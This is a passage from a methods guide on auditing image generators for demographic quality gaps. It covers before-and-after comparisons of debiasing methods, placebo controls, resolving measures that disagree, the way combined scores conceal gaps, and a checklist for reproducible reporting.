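To estimate how much a method changed the gap, the auditor subtracts each template's gap before the method was applied from its gap afterward, then calculates the interval from those 50 differences. A group picked for having the worst score will probably score better on a second test by chance alone, so the before and after measurements should both use new seeds.

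In one test by Kim and colleagues, racial balance improved but the quality gap grew. EntiGen, Bansal and colleagues' method of adding an ethical clause to the prompt, lowered Stable Diffusion v2.1's racial skew from 0.63 to 0.55, but Bias-Q, the average quality gap between racial groups on the CLIP-based measure, rose from 2.06 to 3.07. That increase is more than two and a half times either reported spread, so seed noise is unlikely to explain it, but the test covered only six professions.

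UCE, another debiasing method in the same comparison, had the opposite result for gender. Its skew rose from 0.85 to 0.90 while Bias-Q fell from 1.84 to 1.67. That fall is well within the spreads of 0.63 and 0.71, but skew and Bias-Q still can't be used in place of each other.

Those tests used neutral prompts, so they don't show what happens when a user names a group. A method that steers images towards an even mix could override a request for "an elderly woman", so after the change the auditor should check both quality and whether the images still match the named group. Editing can also affect groups unevenly. Rosenberg and colleagues found that quality fell by 0.085 to 0.592 points, depending on ethnicity.

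A placebo can show whether a change comes from the method's goal or from the process of altering the images. Magid and colleagues optimised images with reward models and ran the same optimisation with a placebo goal called Incompression, which adds fine detail but isn't trained on people's preferences. If one group's images got worse by the same amount with Incompression, the preferences learned by the reward model would not be needed to explain the decline.

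### When measures disagree

If images of elderly women are sharp but often show someone too young, rendering fidelity is good and term adherence is poor, and these two results do not conflict.

Two measures of the same quality really disagree when they show gaps in different directions. Before choosing between them, the auditor should check whether their intervals overlap, because a gap of 0.12 with a wide interval doesn't contradict a gap of zero. The table lists some checks to use if the disagreement remains.

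| Result | What to check |
|---|---|
| An automatic score shows a gap, but raters don't | Whether the score differs on defect-free images of the two groups |
| Raters show a gap, but an automatic score doesn't | Whether the score falls equally when both groups' images are damaged, and whether raters also prefer one group in real photographs |
| Two automatic scores favour different groups | How each compares with human labels for each group |
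| The averages match, but more of one group's images fall below the threshold | The failed images, for a shared defect or scene |

If the checks don't explain the disagreement, the auditor should report both results. Choosing the measure with the larger or smaller gap would make the conclusion depend on what the auditor hoped to find.

Combining the measures into one score hides gaps that run in opposite directions. Suppose images of group A pass 96% of term checks and 80% of defect checks, and images of group B pass 80% and 96%. Both average 88%, so the combined score shows no gap, even though images of group B more often show the wrong person and images of group A more often have defects such as malformed hands. Giving term adherence 60% of the weight puts group A ahead by 3.2 points, and giving defects 60% puts group B ahead by the same amount.

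*FairFlow* (2026) ranks debiasing methods by a trade-off score that combines fairness and image quality, and reports an average of 0.703 for its own method on FLUX.1-dev. A combined score makes it easier to choose between methods, but readers can't tell from it how much image quality fell in exchange for balance, or for which group. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide to testing language models from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to measure the components of a quality separately.

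### Reporting checklist

Miller recommends reporting the difference, its standard error, the confidence interval and the correlation between the two sets of scores, along with the numbers of questions and clusters. The invented audit could report that the mean realism score, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 0.12 higher for "a young woman" than for "an elderly woman" (standard error 0.085, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.29), based on 1,000 pairs in 50 templates. It should also report the correlation between the two sets of scores.

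To let another team repeat the audit, the report should include:

- the claim being tested, the main measure, the quality threshold and the equivalence margin, with the date on which the auditor fixed them
- every template, demographic term and control swap, and how the auditor chose them
- the generator's version, settings, seeds and dates, with any rewritten prompts
- the number of requests, refusals, missing faces and excluded images for each term
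- the version of each measuring model, the exact questions it answered, and its error rates for each group
- how many people rated the images, who they were, what instructions they had, and how well they agreed on each group
- each group's average and its share of images below the threshold, for every measure separately
- each gap with its interval, the unit of analysis (image, template or rater), and the scenes to which the claim applies
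- the number of comparisons run, including those that found nothing, and the method of correction
- the control gaps, with their own intervals
- for an intervention, each group's results before and after
- the images, individual scores and analysis code, or the reason for withholding them
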